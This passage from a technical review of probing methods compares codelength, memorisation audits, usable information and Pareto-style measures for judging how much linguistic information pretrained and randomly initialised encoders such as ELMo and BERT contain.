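Sampling error makes the threshold less exact than it appears in the formula. For a theoretical guarantee, Whitney and colleagues' algorithm accepts that the loss has reached ε only if the estimated loss is at most ε/2, but in their experiments they used ε itself. Under the stricter rule, no ELMo layer would have passed at ε = 0.1 nats, because the lowest loss was 0.08 and the cutoff would have been 0.05.

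### Subtracting the final loss

Excess description length needs no threshold. It is the model cost that Donoway and colleagues calculate by subtracting the final model's loss on new data:

EDL = codelength(n) − n × L_test.

Donoway and colleagues define the surplus slightly differently from Whitney and colleagues. They stop at n labels and use L*, the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could achieve, in place of ε. With that definition,

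EDL = SDL − n × (L_test − L*).

The final probe's loss can't be lower than L*, so the excess is never larger than the surplus. For example, encoder B's 1,000 labels took 840 bits. If its final probe has a loss of 0.25 bits per label on new data and the best possible probe would have 0.1, the excess is 840 − 250 = 590 bits and the surplus is 840 − 100 = 740 bits.

The excess is easier to compute because the experimenter can measure the test loss but usually doesn't know L*. But the excess again depends on the dataset. More training lowers the test loss, so more of the early loss counts as excess. Donoway and colleagues prove that the two measures converge under suitable conditions, but only in bits per label. If the test loss approaches its limit at a rate of 1/√n, which they give for simple parametric models, the difference between the totals grows in proportion to √n.

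A small excess is also ambiguous, like the short model description lengths of the random RoBERTa encoders. Both a random encoder with no usable information and an excellent pretrained one would have an excess near zero, but the random encoder's surplus above an achievable ε would have no limit.

Donoway and colleagues deal with this by comparing the excess with the improvement in performance. They want to know whether further training brings out an ability the language model already had or teaches it a new one. A large improvement for few bits suggests the model already had the ability. They preview an experiment in which first teaching a model a related skill reduced the information thresholds for a task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This resembles comparing encoders with and without pretraining, but it does not involve probes on frozen vectors.

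### Changing the probe

Even with ε fixed, the verdict depends on the probe. The probe that learns fastest from 100 examples is often a simple one that a larger probe outperforms given more data, so using the same probe throughout can favour one encoder on small datasets and another on large ones. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining several probes.

Li and colleagues did so for pretrained vision encoders. They train several probes side by side and predict each label with a weighted mixture that favours the probes with the best recent predictions. As data accumulate, the weight can shift from a simple probe to a complex one. By their formula, choosing among four probes and switching twice during a million labels adds only about 44 bits to the part of the bound that covers switching.

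The choice of probe could matter a good deal for random encoders. Voita and Titov's variational probe labelled constituents from the random layer almost 4 points more accurately than their ordinary probe, so an epsilon sample complexity measured with the ordinary probe alone might greatly overstate how many labels the random encoder needs. Switching between probes doesn't remove the dependence on n, however, because the result is still a total over the whole dataset. Applying a threshold to the mixture's loss-data curve could address both problems, but someone would still have to choose which probes to include.

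### How many examples does it take to tell two probes apart?

Two encoders can also change places from one dataset to the next by chance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to plan for this. The researcher first runs a small pilot study and notes the gap between the two probes' scores. A bound from learning theory then gives a training-set size at which each probe's score should be within half that gap of the best achievable score:

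N = 2 ln(2|F|/δ) / (gap/2)²,

where |F| is the number of different probes that the weights could describe and δ is the accepted probability of failure, which they set to 1 in 100 million. Halving the gap quadruples the number of examples.

They then used simulated test sets to check how often a significance test would detect the difference, aiming for at least 80 per cent of the time, a common standard for statistical power. They compared BERT with a copy damaged by brief training on scrambled text, on the task of detecting whether two words in a sentence had changed places. The accuracy gap was between 9 and 15 points, and 1,024 training and 256 test sentences were enough. The recommendation from the formula was between 17,000 and 50,000 training sentences.

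Smaller gaps took much more data to establish. For telling past from present tense, BERT was usually 3 to 5 points ahead of averaged GloVe vectors. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to establish this reliably, but 4,096 were enough. The recommended training size ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million, depending on the pilot sample. For the swapped-word task, even 16,384 test sentences were too few to establish a difference between a linear probe and a small neural one on BERT's vectors.

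The formula is best treated as a rule of thumb. Zhu and colleagues count 2³² × 769 possible linear probes on BERT, but each of the 769 weights can take 2³² values, which gives (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ combinations. With that count, the recommendations would be about 350 times as large, or nearly 8 million sentences for the damaged BERT. This doesn't affect the simulated significance tests, which don't use the formula.

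None of these comparisons includes a random encoder, but the inverse-square formula gives a rough scale. For a gap of 2.1 points, like the one between ELMo and its random version on parts of speech, it gives about 870,000 training examples. For a gap of 20 points, like the one Zhang and Bowman found with 1 per cent of the labels, it gives fewer than 10,000. A large gap can therefore be as trustworthy as a small one even when it is measured with far fewer labels.

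Codelengths from the online code are harder to estimate precisely than accuracies. In Zhu and colleagues' version of the bound, the margin of error is larger by a factor proportional to n/t₁, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the first block. With Voita and Titov's blocks, n/t₁ is 1,000. The losses are least certain for probes trained on the earliest blocks, and Zhu and colleagues found that these losses sometimes exceed the uniform code's, especially when the labels in the early blocks are unbalanced.

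Relation classification, the smallest of Voita and Titov's seven tasks, is the most vulnerable to this problem. Its first block contains only about seven labels, so the first probe is trained without examples of most of the 19 classes it has to predict. The experiment would have to be repeated with the labels in different orders before anyone could rely on their codelength ratio of 1.3 for this task.

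## Do random encoders score well only because test items repeat the training data?

Repeated test items may explain much of a random encoder's accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, but they explain little on tasks where few items repeat. Ray Choudhury and Kalra go further, arguing that random encoders score nearly as well as pretrained ones largely because the standard test sets are full of items the probe saw in training. They say that on better test sets, ordinary accuracy would separate the two kinds of encoder, and codelength might not be needed. Their audit did find a lot of repetition, but in their own experiments the random encoders were already far behind on most tasks before any repeated items were removed.

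### An audit of 17 datasets

The audit covered 17 datasets for ten tasks, including the seven tasks that Voita and Titov used. The other three are chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases), dependency prediction (deciding whether two words are grammatically linked) and semantic proto-role labelling (recording properties such as whether a participant in an event is aware of it).

The main rule, Mem-Exact, flags a test item if the same word or phrase occurs in the training data with only one label. For example, if "Google" is always labelled an organisation in the training data, a probe can label it in the test set from memory, without using the sentence. For tasks that label pairs, the whole pair has to recur.

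Single words recur much more often than pairs of phrases. The rule flagged 97.1 per cent of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank and 98.1 per cent of those in OntoNotes, the corpus Voita and Titov used for their part-of-speech results. It flagged 70.5 per cent of OntoNotes entities, 45.0 per cent of constituents and 32.1 per cent of semantic roles, but only 3.4 per cent of the relations in SemEval.

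The part-of-speech figures can't be right if the rule works as described. If 97.1 per cent of Penn Treebank test words had only one tag in training, and that tag was correct, then giving each word its most frequent tag would be right at least 97.1 per cent of the time, but Zhang and Bowman found that it was right 89.9 per cent of the time.

A second rule, Mem-Freq, has a similar problem. It flags items whose labels can be guessed correctly from the label frequencies in training, which should include everything that Mem-Exact flags. Yet it flagged only 42.0 per cent of the Penn Treebank items. If Mem-Freq was meant to cover only words with several labels, its share and Mem-Exact's should not add up to more than 100 per cent, but they do.

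One possible explanation is that Mem-Exact actually flagged every test word that occurs in training with its correct tag, even if the word also occurs there with other tags. For example, if "Met" appeared in training as both a noun and a verb, a probe couldn't tag it from memory alone. The rule as described would keep "Met" in the filtered test set, but the looser rule would remove it.

### Accuracy without the flagged items

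Ray Choudhury and Kalra compared BERT and RoBERTa with re-initialised copies, using vectors from the top layer. They trained a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on the full training data, then tested each with and without the flagged items. They trained each probe three times and kept the best run. Accuracy varied by at most about 0.1 per cent between runs.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for BERT and the linear probe. The scores on all items were calculated from the filtered scores and the percentage drops in the paper.

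| Task and dataset | Items flagged | Pretrained, all items | Random, all items | Pretrained, unflagged | Random, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, Penn Treebank | 97.1 | 96.8 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| Entities, CoNLL-2003 | 86.9 | 96.8 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 54.3 |
| Dependency labels, Penn Treebank | 62.2 | 86.6 | 52.6 | 78.6 | 33.6 |
| Constituents, OntoNotes | 45.0 | 71.7 | 46.2 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
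| Semantic roles, OntoNotes | 32.1 | 73.3 | 51.0 | 67.8 | 44.5 |
| Relations, SemEval | 3.4 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 55.1 | 22.4 |
| Dependency prediction, Penn Treebank | 68.0 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| Pronoun resolution, DPR | 29.0 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 49.7 |

Removing the flagged items widens the part-of-speech gap between pretrained and random encoders from 31 to 59 points, and the gaps for entities and dependency labels also grow considerably. With the larger probe, the part-of-speech gap grows from 14 points (97.1 against 82.9) to 35 (84.3 against 48.8). RoBERTa gives similar results, with filtered scores of 83.5 against 19.9 for the linear probe and 84.9 against 48.0 for the larger one.

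However, the gap of 31 points was already obvious. On the full test set, random BERT scored far below pretrained BERT, and with either probe it did worse than the most-frequent-tag rule. The gap is also clear on the flagged items, where the figures in the table imply that the linear probe labelled about 97 per cent correctly with pretrained BERT and 67 per cent with random BERT. These experiments therefore don't reproduce the near-equal accuracies they are supposed to explain.

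On constituents, semantic roles and relations, the filter changes the gap by less than 2 points. The paper still counts constituents and semantic roles among the 11 datasets on which the random encoder's accuracy drops more, because it measures the drop as a percentage of the original score. For constituents, random BERT loses 17.4 per cent of its score and pretrained BERT loses 13.3 per cent, but in percentage points pretrained BERT loses slightly more (9.6 against 8.0).

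### Where the gap stays small

Dependency prediction has many repeated items, so if repetition were narrowing the gap between pretrained and random encoders, removing the repeats should widen it. With the linear probe on the Penn Treebank, the gap instead shrinks from 2.6 points to 1.3. For RoBERTa, the random copy even scores slightly higher than the pretrained model, at 64.2 per cent against 63.9.

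The design of the probe can probably explain these scores better than repetition can. Ray Choudhury and Kalra give the probe the average of the two words' vectors. A linear probe on an average can only add up a score for each word. It can learn that some words are more likely than others to have a grammatical link, but it can't detect whether these two words are linked to each other. The larger probe can combine the two words in other ways. After filtering, it scores 86.7 per cent on pretrained BERT and 80.1 on random BERT. Filtering still reduces the gap between them slightly, from 7.8 points to 6.7.

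On DPR, a set of difficult pronouns, the linear probe scores close to chance with either encoder. The larger probe reaches 59.9 per cent with pretrained BERT and 49.7 with random BERT, but only 51.6 with pretrained RoBERTa. DPR has fewer than 1,800 training examples, which may be too few for the probe to learn the task.

Test scores can also mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In OntoNotes coreference, about 78 per cent of the test pairs have the label "no", so a probe can score 78 per cent by always answering "no". With the linear probe, removing the flagged items raised accuracy for every encoder. After Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the labels, BERT scored 70.5 per cent and its random copy 60.4.

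### Can repeats explain random ELMo's scores?

The near-equal accuracies came from Voita and Titov's partly random ELMo, which Ray Choudhury and Kalra did not test. But for each of the seven tasks, the two papers' test sets are the same size and apparently identical, so the audit puts an upper limit on how much exact repeats could have raised random ELMo's accuracy.

If random ELMo's probe labelled every flagged item correctly, those items would give it 32.1 correct answers per 100 items on semantic roles. It actually got 84.4, so at least 52.3 must have come from the 67.9 unflagged items, an accuracy of at least 77 per cent. The next table repeats this calculation for five tasks and adds random BERT's score on the unflagged items with the larger probe.

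| Task | Items flagged | Random ELMo, all items | Random ELMo, unflagged (at least) | Random BERT, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 3.4 | 69.1 | 68 | 26.0 |
| Semantic roles | 32.1 | 84.4 | 77 | 51.1 |
| Dependency labels | 38.0 | 90.3 | 84 | 42.4 |
| Constituents | 45.0 | 77.6 | 59 | 49.0 |
| Entities | 70.5 | 93.5 | 78 | 38.5 |

For coreference, the minimum is 85 per cent, though the many "no" labels make that less impressive. So on six of the seven tasks, random ELMo does well on items that are not exact repeats. Memorising individual words may still help the probe, since "shaman" and "herbs" can each appear in its training data even if the pair does not.

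Random ELMo most likely does so much better than random BERT because its embeddings are trained. The experiments also differ in other ways. Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged vectors from the top of the network, while Voita and Titov used first-layer vectors, which had passed through only one random layer, and a probe that learned how to weight the words in a span.

In part-of-speech tagging, repeats could in principle account for all of random ELMo's correct answers, because the rule flags 98.1 per cent of the items as solvable from memory and random ELMo got 95.7 per cent right. But pretrained ELMo got about 4,450 more words right than random ELMo, and only about 4,100 test words are unflagged. At least some of pretrained ELMo's advantage must therefore come from flagged words.

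### What the filter selects

On the Penn Treebank, the filter keeps about 1,640 of 56,684 test words. These words differ from ordinary text because common words such as "the" mostly disappear, and many of the remaining words are probably new to the probe.

That puts a fully random encoder at a particular disadvantage because its embeddings, unlike pretrained BERT's, don't help the probe with unfamiliar words. A large gap on the filtered items could therefore come from the embeddings alone, even if pretraining had taught the upper layers nothing about parts of speech.

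Zhang and Bowman's smallest training set also left many test words unseen, and about two thirds of the part-of-speech gap there was already present between the two encoders' embeddings. Finding the equivalent share for BERT would require two scores on the filtered items that the paper doesn't report, one for BERT's trained embeddings and one for a version that keeps those embeddings and randomises only the layers above.

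The filter also removes items because their labels are easy to guess, so accuracy should drop somewhat however a probe works. A larger drop for random encoders could mean that they rely more on memorisation, or just that they are worse at difficult items.

The paper's third rule, Mem-Uniform, gives a rough check on the filtering results, because Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that probes do not use it. The rule flags items that a uniform guess gets right. Removing those items still cuts random BERT's linear-probe score on Penn Treebank dependency labels by 29 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Mem-Exact. A drop in accuracy after filtering therefore does not by itself show that the probe was using the rule.

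Filtering is still useful for the narrower question of whether a probe can generalise to new words and phrases, because a test set in which 97 per cent of the items are familiar is a poor measure of that. Reporting results on familiar and unfamiliar items separately would answer the question without discarding most of the test set.

### The argument that codelength adds nothing

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also make a theoretical argument against codelength. Statisticians developed the minimum description length principle to choose between kinds of model for one dataset, but a probing experiment uses one kind of probe on two sets of representations. They ask what a difference in codelength between the two sets could mean.

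Their argument starts from a standard approximation. For a sufficiently regular model with p adjustable parameters and n labels,

codelength ≈ −log₂ P(labels | best-fitting parameters) + (p/2) log₂ n + C.

The first term measures how well the best-fitting probe predicts the labels. The other two give the number of bits needed to describe the probe. As the number of labels n grows, the uncertainty in each parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so specifying each parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits. Doubling the dataset adds half a bit per parameter. C doesn't grow with n.

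Ray Choudhury and Kalra treat C as negligible for large n. The model's part of the codelength then depends only on p and n, which are the same for a pretrained and a random encoder. They conclude that codelengths don't depend on the representations when there are many labels, and question whether codelength is inherently better than accuracy.

As they word it, the conclusion does not follow, because the first term still depends on the representations. If the labels are harder to predict from the random encoder, its codelength will be longer even if the models take the same number of bits to encode. The argument would show only that codelength adds nothing to log loss, not that it is equivalent to accuracy, which ignores the probabilities that the probe assigns.

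#### Is the dataset large enough?

Grünwald (2004) warns in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* that the approximation is generally valid only if p is much smaller than n. A linear probe that assigns 45 tags from BERT's 768-number vectors has 34,605 parameters, including one bias per tag, and the Penn Treebank has about 27 training labels per parameter. For relation classification, a linear probe with 19 classes has 14,611 parameters but only 8,000 training examples, so the approximation can't apply.

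Voita and Titov's results suggest that even 950,028 labels are too few for C to be negligible. The smallest of their ten part-of-speech probes had one hidden layer of 50 units and about 53,000 weights, so (p/2) log₂ n is about 530,000 bits. But on ELMo's first layer, the entire online code, including the bits for the labels, was at most 96 kilobits long for each of the ten probes. For the formula to give the right total, C would have to be below −430,000 bits.

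Voita and Titov's probes were not linear, and they did not report a codelength for a linear one. But a linear probe on the same ELMo vectors would have about 46,000 parameters, nearly as many as their smallest probe, so its predicted codelength would be similarly high.

#### Is a probe a regular model?

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states that the approximation also holds for generalised linear models, which include linear probes of this kind. Ray Choudhury and Kalra are therefore right to distinguish a linear probe from the deep networks for which they reject the formula.

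But Voita and Titov used nonlinear probes. For the control tasks, their standard probe had two hidden layers. In the random-encoder experiments, the probe also learned how to weight the words in each span. Networks with hidden units don't meet the usual regularity conditions. For example, if a hidden unit has no effect on the output, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the predictions, so the data don't determine them.

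Linear probes can also break the conditions. The best-fitting parameters must stay away from the edge of their permitted range, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) also notes. If the vectors for one tag can be separated perfectly from all the others, the probe can always improve its fit by making its weights larger, so no finite weights fit best. This may happen more often with a good encoder, because good representations make tags easier to separate.

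#### The constant that the argument leaves out

For many models, the approximation gives the constant explicitly:

C = −(p/2) log₂ 2π + log₂ ∫ √det I(θ) dθ.

I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how well the data distinguish θ from nearby parameter values. The integral roughly measures how many distinguishable sets of predictions the model can make.

C matters little when a researcher compares a large model with a small one on a large dataset, because the difference in their (p/2) log₂ n terms is much greater. But when the researcher uses the same probe on two encoders, those terms are equal, so any difference in the length of the model description comes from C, which Ray Choudhury and Kalra drop.

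For a classifier, the Fisher information depends on the input vectors, so C can differ between encoders. Suppose a probe has one weight and one input number, which is 1 for every word with encoder A, but 1 for a tenth of the words and 0 for the rest with encoder B. Only a tenth of the labels help to determine the weight with encoder B, so the model takes ½ log₂ 10, or about 1.7, fewer bits to describe, however large the dataset is. A difference of that size in each of 34,605 parameters would add up to about 57,000 bits, more than half of Voita and Titov's total for ELMo's first layer.

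Nobody seems to have calculated the real difference for a pretrained encoder and its random copy. The exact model cost is impractical to compute by brute force even for a simple classifier. *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015) points out that for logistic regression with only 100 binary labels, this cost is a sum over 2¹⁰⁰ possible label sequences.

The part of the online code's length that is due to the model may also differ from (p/2) log₂ n, even for a regular model and a very large dataset. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, the formula holds for this kind of code only on average, and only if one of the model's distributions generated the data. If none of them did, the log n term needs a correction. For a model with one parameter, the correction multiplies that term by the actual variance of the data divided by the variance under the closest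 distribution in the model.

A linear probe is unlikely to match the true relation between vectors and labels exactly, and the mismatch could differ between a pretrained and a random encoder. The resulting difference in description length would grow with the dataset, unlike a difference in C.

Experiments also contradict the idea that model code length depends only on p and n. With the same starting probe and number of labels, Voita and Titov's variational code produced a much larger pruned probe for random tags than for real ones. Zhang and colleagues found different model code lengths for random and pretrained RoBERTa.

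Ray Choudhury and Kalra may still be right that the model's description length contributes little to the comparison on large datasets. A lasting difference in loss between the two encoders would eventually outweigh the difference in model description length. Voita and Titov's pruned probes were also about the same size for pretrained and random ELMo. If they are right, log loss on new data would lead to nearly the same conclusion as codelength, with much less computation.

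Codelength does not correct for repeated items either, because the online code transmits the training labels, which also contain repeats. Once a probe has learned that "the" is a determiner, the label of every later "the" takes very few bits. A researcher could apply Ray Choudhury and Kalra's idea to codelength by counting only the bits used for words that did not occur in earlier blocks.

### Limits of the claim and later work

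Ray Choudhury and Kalra warn against extending their findings to datasets they did not examine, and they offer no automatic method for removing the biases they found. They also say that codelength may be unnecessary for some datasets, particularly large ones, and that they do not intend a general criticism of information-theoretic probing.

An earlier paper, *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (2022), gives some support to their view of the datasets. It tested language models trained further on question answering and found that probes on these tasks can exploit spurious correlations in the data. The further training barely changed the probes' scores before the dataset bias was corrected, but improved them as expected afterward. However, the paper compared pretrained models before and after further training, so it doesn't test the explanation for random encoders.

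A limited search found no published reply to the 2023 paper and no study that repeated its filtered comparison. Testing Voita and Titov's random ELMo on the filtered items would be the most direct check, since it would show how much of the original 2.1-point part-of-speech gap comes from the few words the probe could not have memorised.

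## What does ease of extraction measure that total information does not?

A random encoder can preserve all the information its input holds about a label, and a pretrained encoder can't preserve more. A measure of total information therefore can't rank a pretrained encoder above a random one that loses no information. Pretraining can make the information easier to extract, but researchers define "easier" in several ways, and these definitions could rank the same two encoders differently.

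### Total information

The entropy of a label is the average number of bits an ideal code needs for one label:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

For the 16 part-of-speech tags in one English treebank, it is 3.61 bits. It would be 4 bits if all the tags were equally common. H(T | R) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows the representation R, and mutual information is the difference:

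I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

A representation that always determined the tag would have 3.61 bits of mutual information with it, and an irrelevant one would have none.

According to the data processing inequality, computation can't increase mutual information. For any function f,

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X),

because anyone who has X can compute f(X) from it. An encoder is a function of its input sentence, so its vectors contain at most as much information about a label as the sentence does. It may seem odd that pretraining on billions of words adds nothing. But the definition assumes a predictor that already knows the true probability of every tag in every sentence, and such a predictor has nothing to gain from pretraining.

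If f never maps two inputs to the same output, the two sides are equal, because the predictor can recover X from f(X). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assume that BERT produces a different vector for every word in every sentence, so its vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences themselves. They add that vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution would also all differ with probability 1.

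Most random encoders should therefore lose no information either. Pimentel and colleagues ignore the limited precision with which computers store vectors, but the vectors have plenty of room. Specifying a 20-word sentence from a vocabulary of 50,000 words takes about 312 bits, and a vector of 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each holds 32,768.

Some architectures give different inputs the same vector, whatever their weights. An encoder that averages its word vectors gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector. A forward-only language model gives "Met" the same vector whatever comes after it. Zhang and Bowman's random encoder reads in both directions, so its vectors should contain at least as much total information as those of their forward-only pretrained models, and probably more.

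### What the best possible probe would show

A probe's expected log loss on new data is never lower than the entropy it estimates:

log loss = H(T | R) + KL,

where the Kullback–Leibler term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. On this view, it makes no difference whether the representation encodes the property or the probe learned the task.

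But they also point out that a perfect probe would only return the information in the original sentence, which makes the search for syntax in BERT's vectors "nonsensical" under this definition. They propose to measure the gain over a control function c, which removes the context from each vector:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

In the experiments, the control function c replaces BERT's vector for a word with a context-free vector for the same word. If the probes are perfect and the control preserves word identity, the gain from using BERT's vector instead is the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the tag once the word is known. This amount is a property of the language, so it would be the same for BERT and for any random encoder that loses no information.

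Pimentel and colleagues prefer control functions to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, partly because a lookup table with no learned weights is the best possible probe for a control task. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent for selecting a probe, provided the control is random.

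Their experiments covered 11 languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table gives the test loss in bits per word for part-of-speech tagging in four of the languages. FastText is a set of pretrained context-free vectors built from pieces of each word's spelling. The last two columns use a random vector for each distinct word, trained along with the probe in one column and kept fixed in the other.

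| Language | Training words | BERT | FastText | Random, trained | Random, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 1.43 |

FastText and both kinds of random vector identify only the word, so if every word has its own vector, they all carry the same total information about the tag. Yet in Czech, the loss with fixed random vectors is five times the loss with fastText. Most of that difference must come from how well the probes learned from a finite dataset. Unfamiliar words are a likely cause, as with Zhang and Bowman's random embeddings.

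BERT's estimated gain over fastText in Turkish is −0.13 bits, although the true gain can't be negative. The estimated gain was positive in only five of the 11 languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning from limited data. Their estimates of total information therefore partly measure ease of extraction. They conclude that the field should focus on ease of extraction and define it rigorously, but they don't attempt a definition.

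### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To anyone else they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the predictor to a family V, such as all linear classifiers, and define

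H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V achieves on Y given X,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without any input. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Decryption creates usable information, although it adds nothing to the total.

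An encoder can make information easier to extract without adding any. Suppose the input is two random bits, a and b, and the label is 1 if they differ. One encoder outputs a and b unchanged, and another outputs a and the label. Both outputs contain the full bit of information about the label, and the input can be recovered from either. A linear probe gets no usable information about the label from the first output, because the best it can do is assign each label a probability of one half, but it gets the full bit from the second. A probe with a hidden layer gets the full bit from both.

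Usable information can therefore be higher for a pretrained encoder than for a random one that loses nothing, but the gap depends on the predictor family V. As V grows to include all functions, the gap must disappear, or reverse if pretraining discarded relevant information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the encoder stores a property. For example, a linear family tests whether the property is linearly readable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same definition of usable information and notes that a representation can have high total information but little that a linear predictor can use.

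Usable information is defined by the best predictor in V, regardless of how many labeled examples are needed to find it. Hewitt and colleagues say explicitly that it does not measure sample efficiency. In the earlier formula for codelength, n L∞ + R(n), usable information depends on the limiting loss L∞ but not on R(n), the extra bits needed for learning, provided that training eventually finds the best probe. Two encoders with the same limiting loss would have the same usable information even if R(n) were ten times as large for one of them.

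In practice, an experimenter estimates usable information from a finite sample. Xu and colleagues prove that the error is, with high probability, at most

4 × (complexity of V) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N),

where N is the number of examples, B limits the size of the log-probabilities and the bound fails with probability at most 2δ. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N. The guarantee is loose for comparing encoders, though. With B at 10 bits, δ at 0.01 and the 2.07 million words Voita and Titov used, the second term alone is 0.04 bits. Their codelengths for ELMo and its random version differ by only 0.05 bits per word. The actual error is probably much smaller than the bound.

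### Information beyond a baseline

A representation can be useful for a task and still score below a simple baseline. Hewitt and colleagues imagine one that encodes only the tags that word identity does not determine, which is exactly the information that plain word embeddings lack. Since most words are unambiguous, a probe would do worse on this representation than on the embeddings, and subtracting the embeddings' score from its score would give a negative result.

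Their remedy, conditional probing, gives the probe the baseline B as well. One probe receives B joined to the representation R, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

If the probe is unlimited and the baseline is computed from R, this equals the gain that Pimentel and colleagues define. With a limited probe the two can differ, because the ordinary method requires the probe to recover the word from the contextual vector, while conditional probing gives the probe the word directly. Providing the word would also rule out negative gains like the Turkish one, except those caused by estimation error.

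Hewitt and colleagues tested linear probes on ELMo and RoBERTa. For coarse part-of-speech tags, ELMo's first layer scored 0.20 bits above the embeddings and its second layer 0.16 bits above them by simple subtraction, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 bits by conditional probing. About half of the second layer's apparent disadvantage relative to the first was therefore information that the embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information missing from the embeddings also lasted into deeper layers than simple subtraction suggested. Conditioning did not change RoBERTa's results for named entities and sentiment.

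In theory, conditioning can't lower the figure, because a probe with both inputs can ignore one of them. Yet for sentiment on ELMo's first layer, the figure fell from 0.18 to 0.17 bits. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the estimates depend on how well the probes were trained.

Hewitt and colleagues did not test random encoders, but their method, conditional probing, suits the comparison between pretrained ELMo and the partly random version. The two models share embeddings, and using these as the baseline B would measure what each model's upper layers add. On coreference, Voita and Titov's random layer had a longer code than its embeddings. The layer may contribute nothing, or it may mix a useful signal with the words and make the words harder to read. Conditional probing would help distinguish these explanations.

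An experimenter could also use the random encoder's vector as B and measure what the pretrained vector adds to it. The true amount added is never negative, so a positive result would not show that the pretrained encoder is better overall. The experimenter would also need to swap the two encoders and measure what the random one adds.

Hewitt and colleagues note that conditional probing also works with codelength. Joining the vectors would then no longer be guaranteed to help, because a probe trained on few labels can overfit to a thousand extra inputs.

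### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) evaluates probes by their complexity as well as their accuracy. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes for each representation form a curve. The area under this curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how much accuracy the representation allows at each level of complexity. The area is finite only if the experimenter sets a maximum complexity.

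Pimentel and colleagues argue that neither a probe's accuracy nor its simplicity is enough alone. Maximising accuracy amounts to measuring total information. Restricting probes to the simplest linear ones makes vectors that only identify the word look better than BERT, because a very simple probe can't use much besides the word's identity.

They tried several definitions of complexity. For linear probes, they used the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which measures the overall size of the weights. For probes with up to five layers, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could memorise. Unlike a control task, shuffling can give the same word a different label each time it appears.

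The table compares hypervolumes for BERT with those for a baseline that gives each distinct word a fixed random vector. In parsing, the probe is given the vectors for the whole sentence and has to find the word that each word depends on.

| Task | Measure of complexity | BERT | Random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, English | Nuclear norm | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech, English | Shuffled labels | 0.79 | 0.70 |
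| Parts of speech, Marathi | Nuclear norm | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech, Marathi | Rank | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Parts of speech, Marathi | Shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Parsing, English | Shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Parsing, Marathi | Shuffled labels | 0.25 | 0.24 |

For Marathi parts of speech, BERT is well ahead under two definitions of complexity and slightly behind under the third, which uses shuffled labels. Different probe architectures may contribute to this, but the shuffled-label measure also favours context-free vectors. If a common word appears 50 times with shuffled labels, a probe that receives the same vector each time can't memorise all the labels. BERT's vectors differ between occurrences, so its probe can memorise more of them and counts as more complex. A random network that mixes in context would also give each occurrence its own vector, so it would not have the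 advantage that context-free vectors have. The Marathi result therefore does not show that a random encoder would beat BERT.

A different weakness of the nuclear norm is that it depends on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every vector by ten lets the probe make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, which cuts the norm to a tenth. A pretrained encoder and its random copy may well produce vectors of different lengths, so a fair comparison has to put them on the same scale first.

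BERT's lead over random word vectors also depends on the task. In English, under the shuffled-label measure, it is 0.18 for parsing and 0.09 for part-of-speech tagging. Pimentel and colleagues recommend harder tasks because looking up each word's most frequent tag already gives 86 per cent accuracy on the English tagging task.

They also object that an experimenter who computes a codelength from a prior over the probe's weights can choose a prior that favours some probes over others.

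### Bayesian evidence

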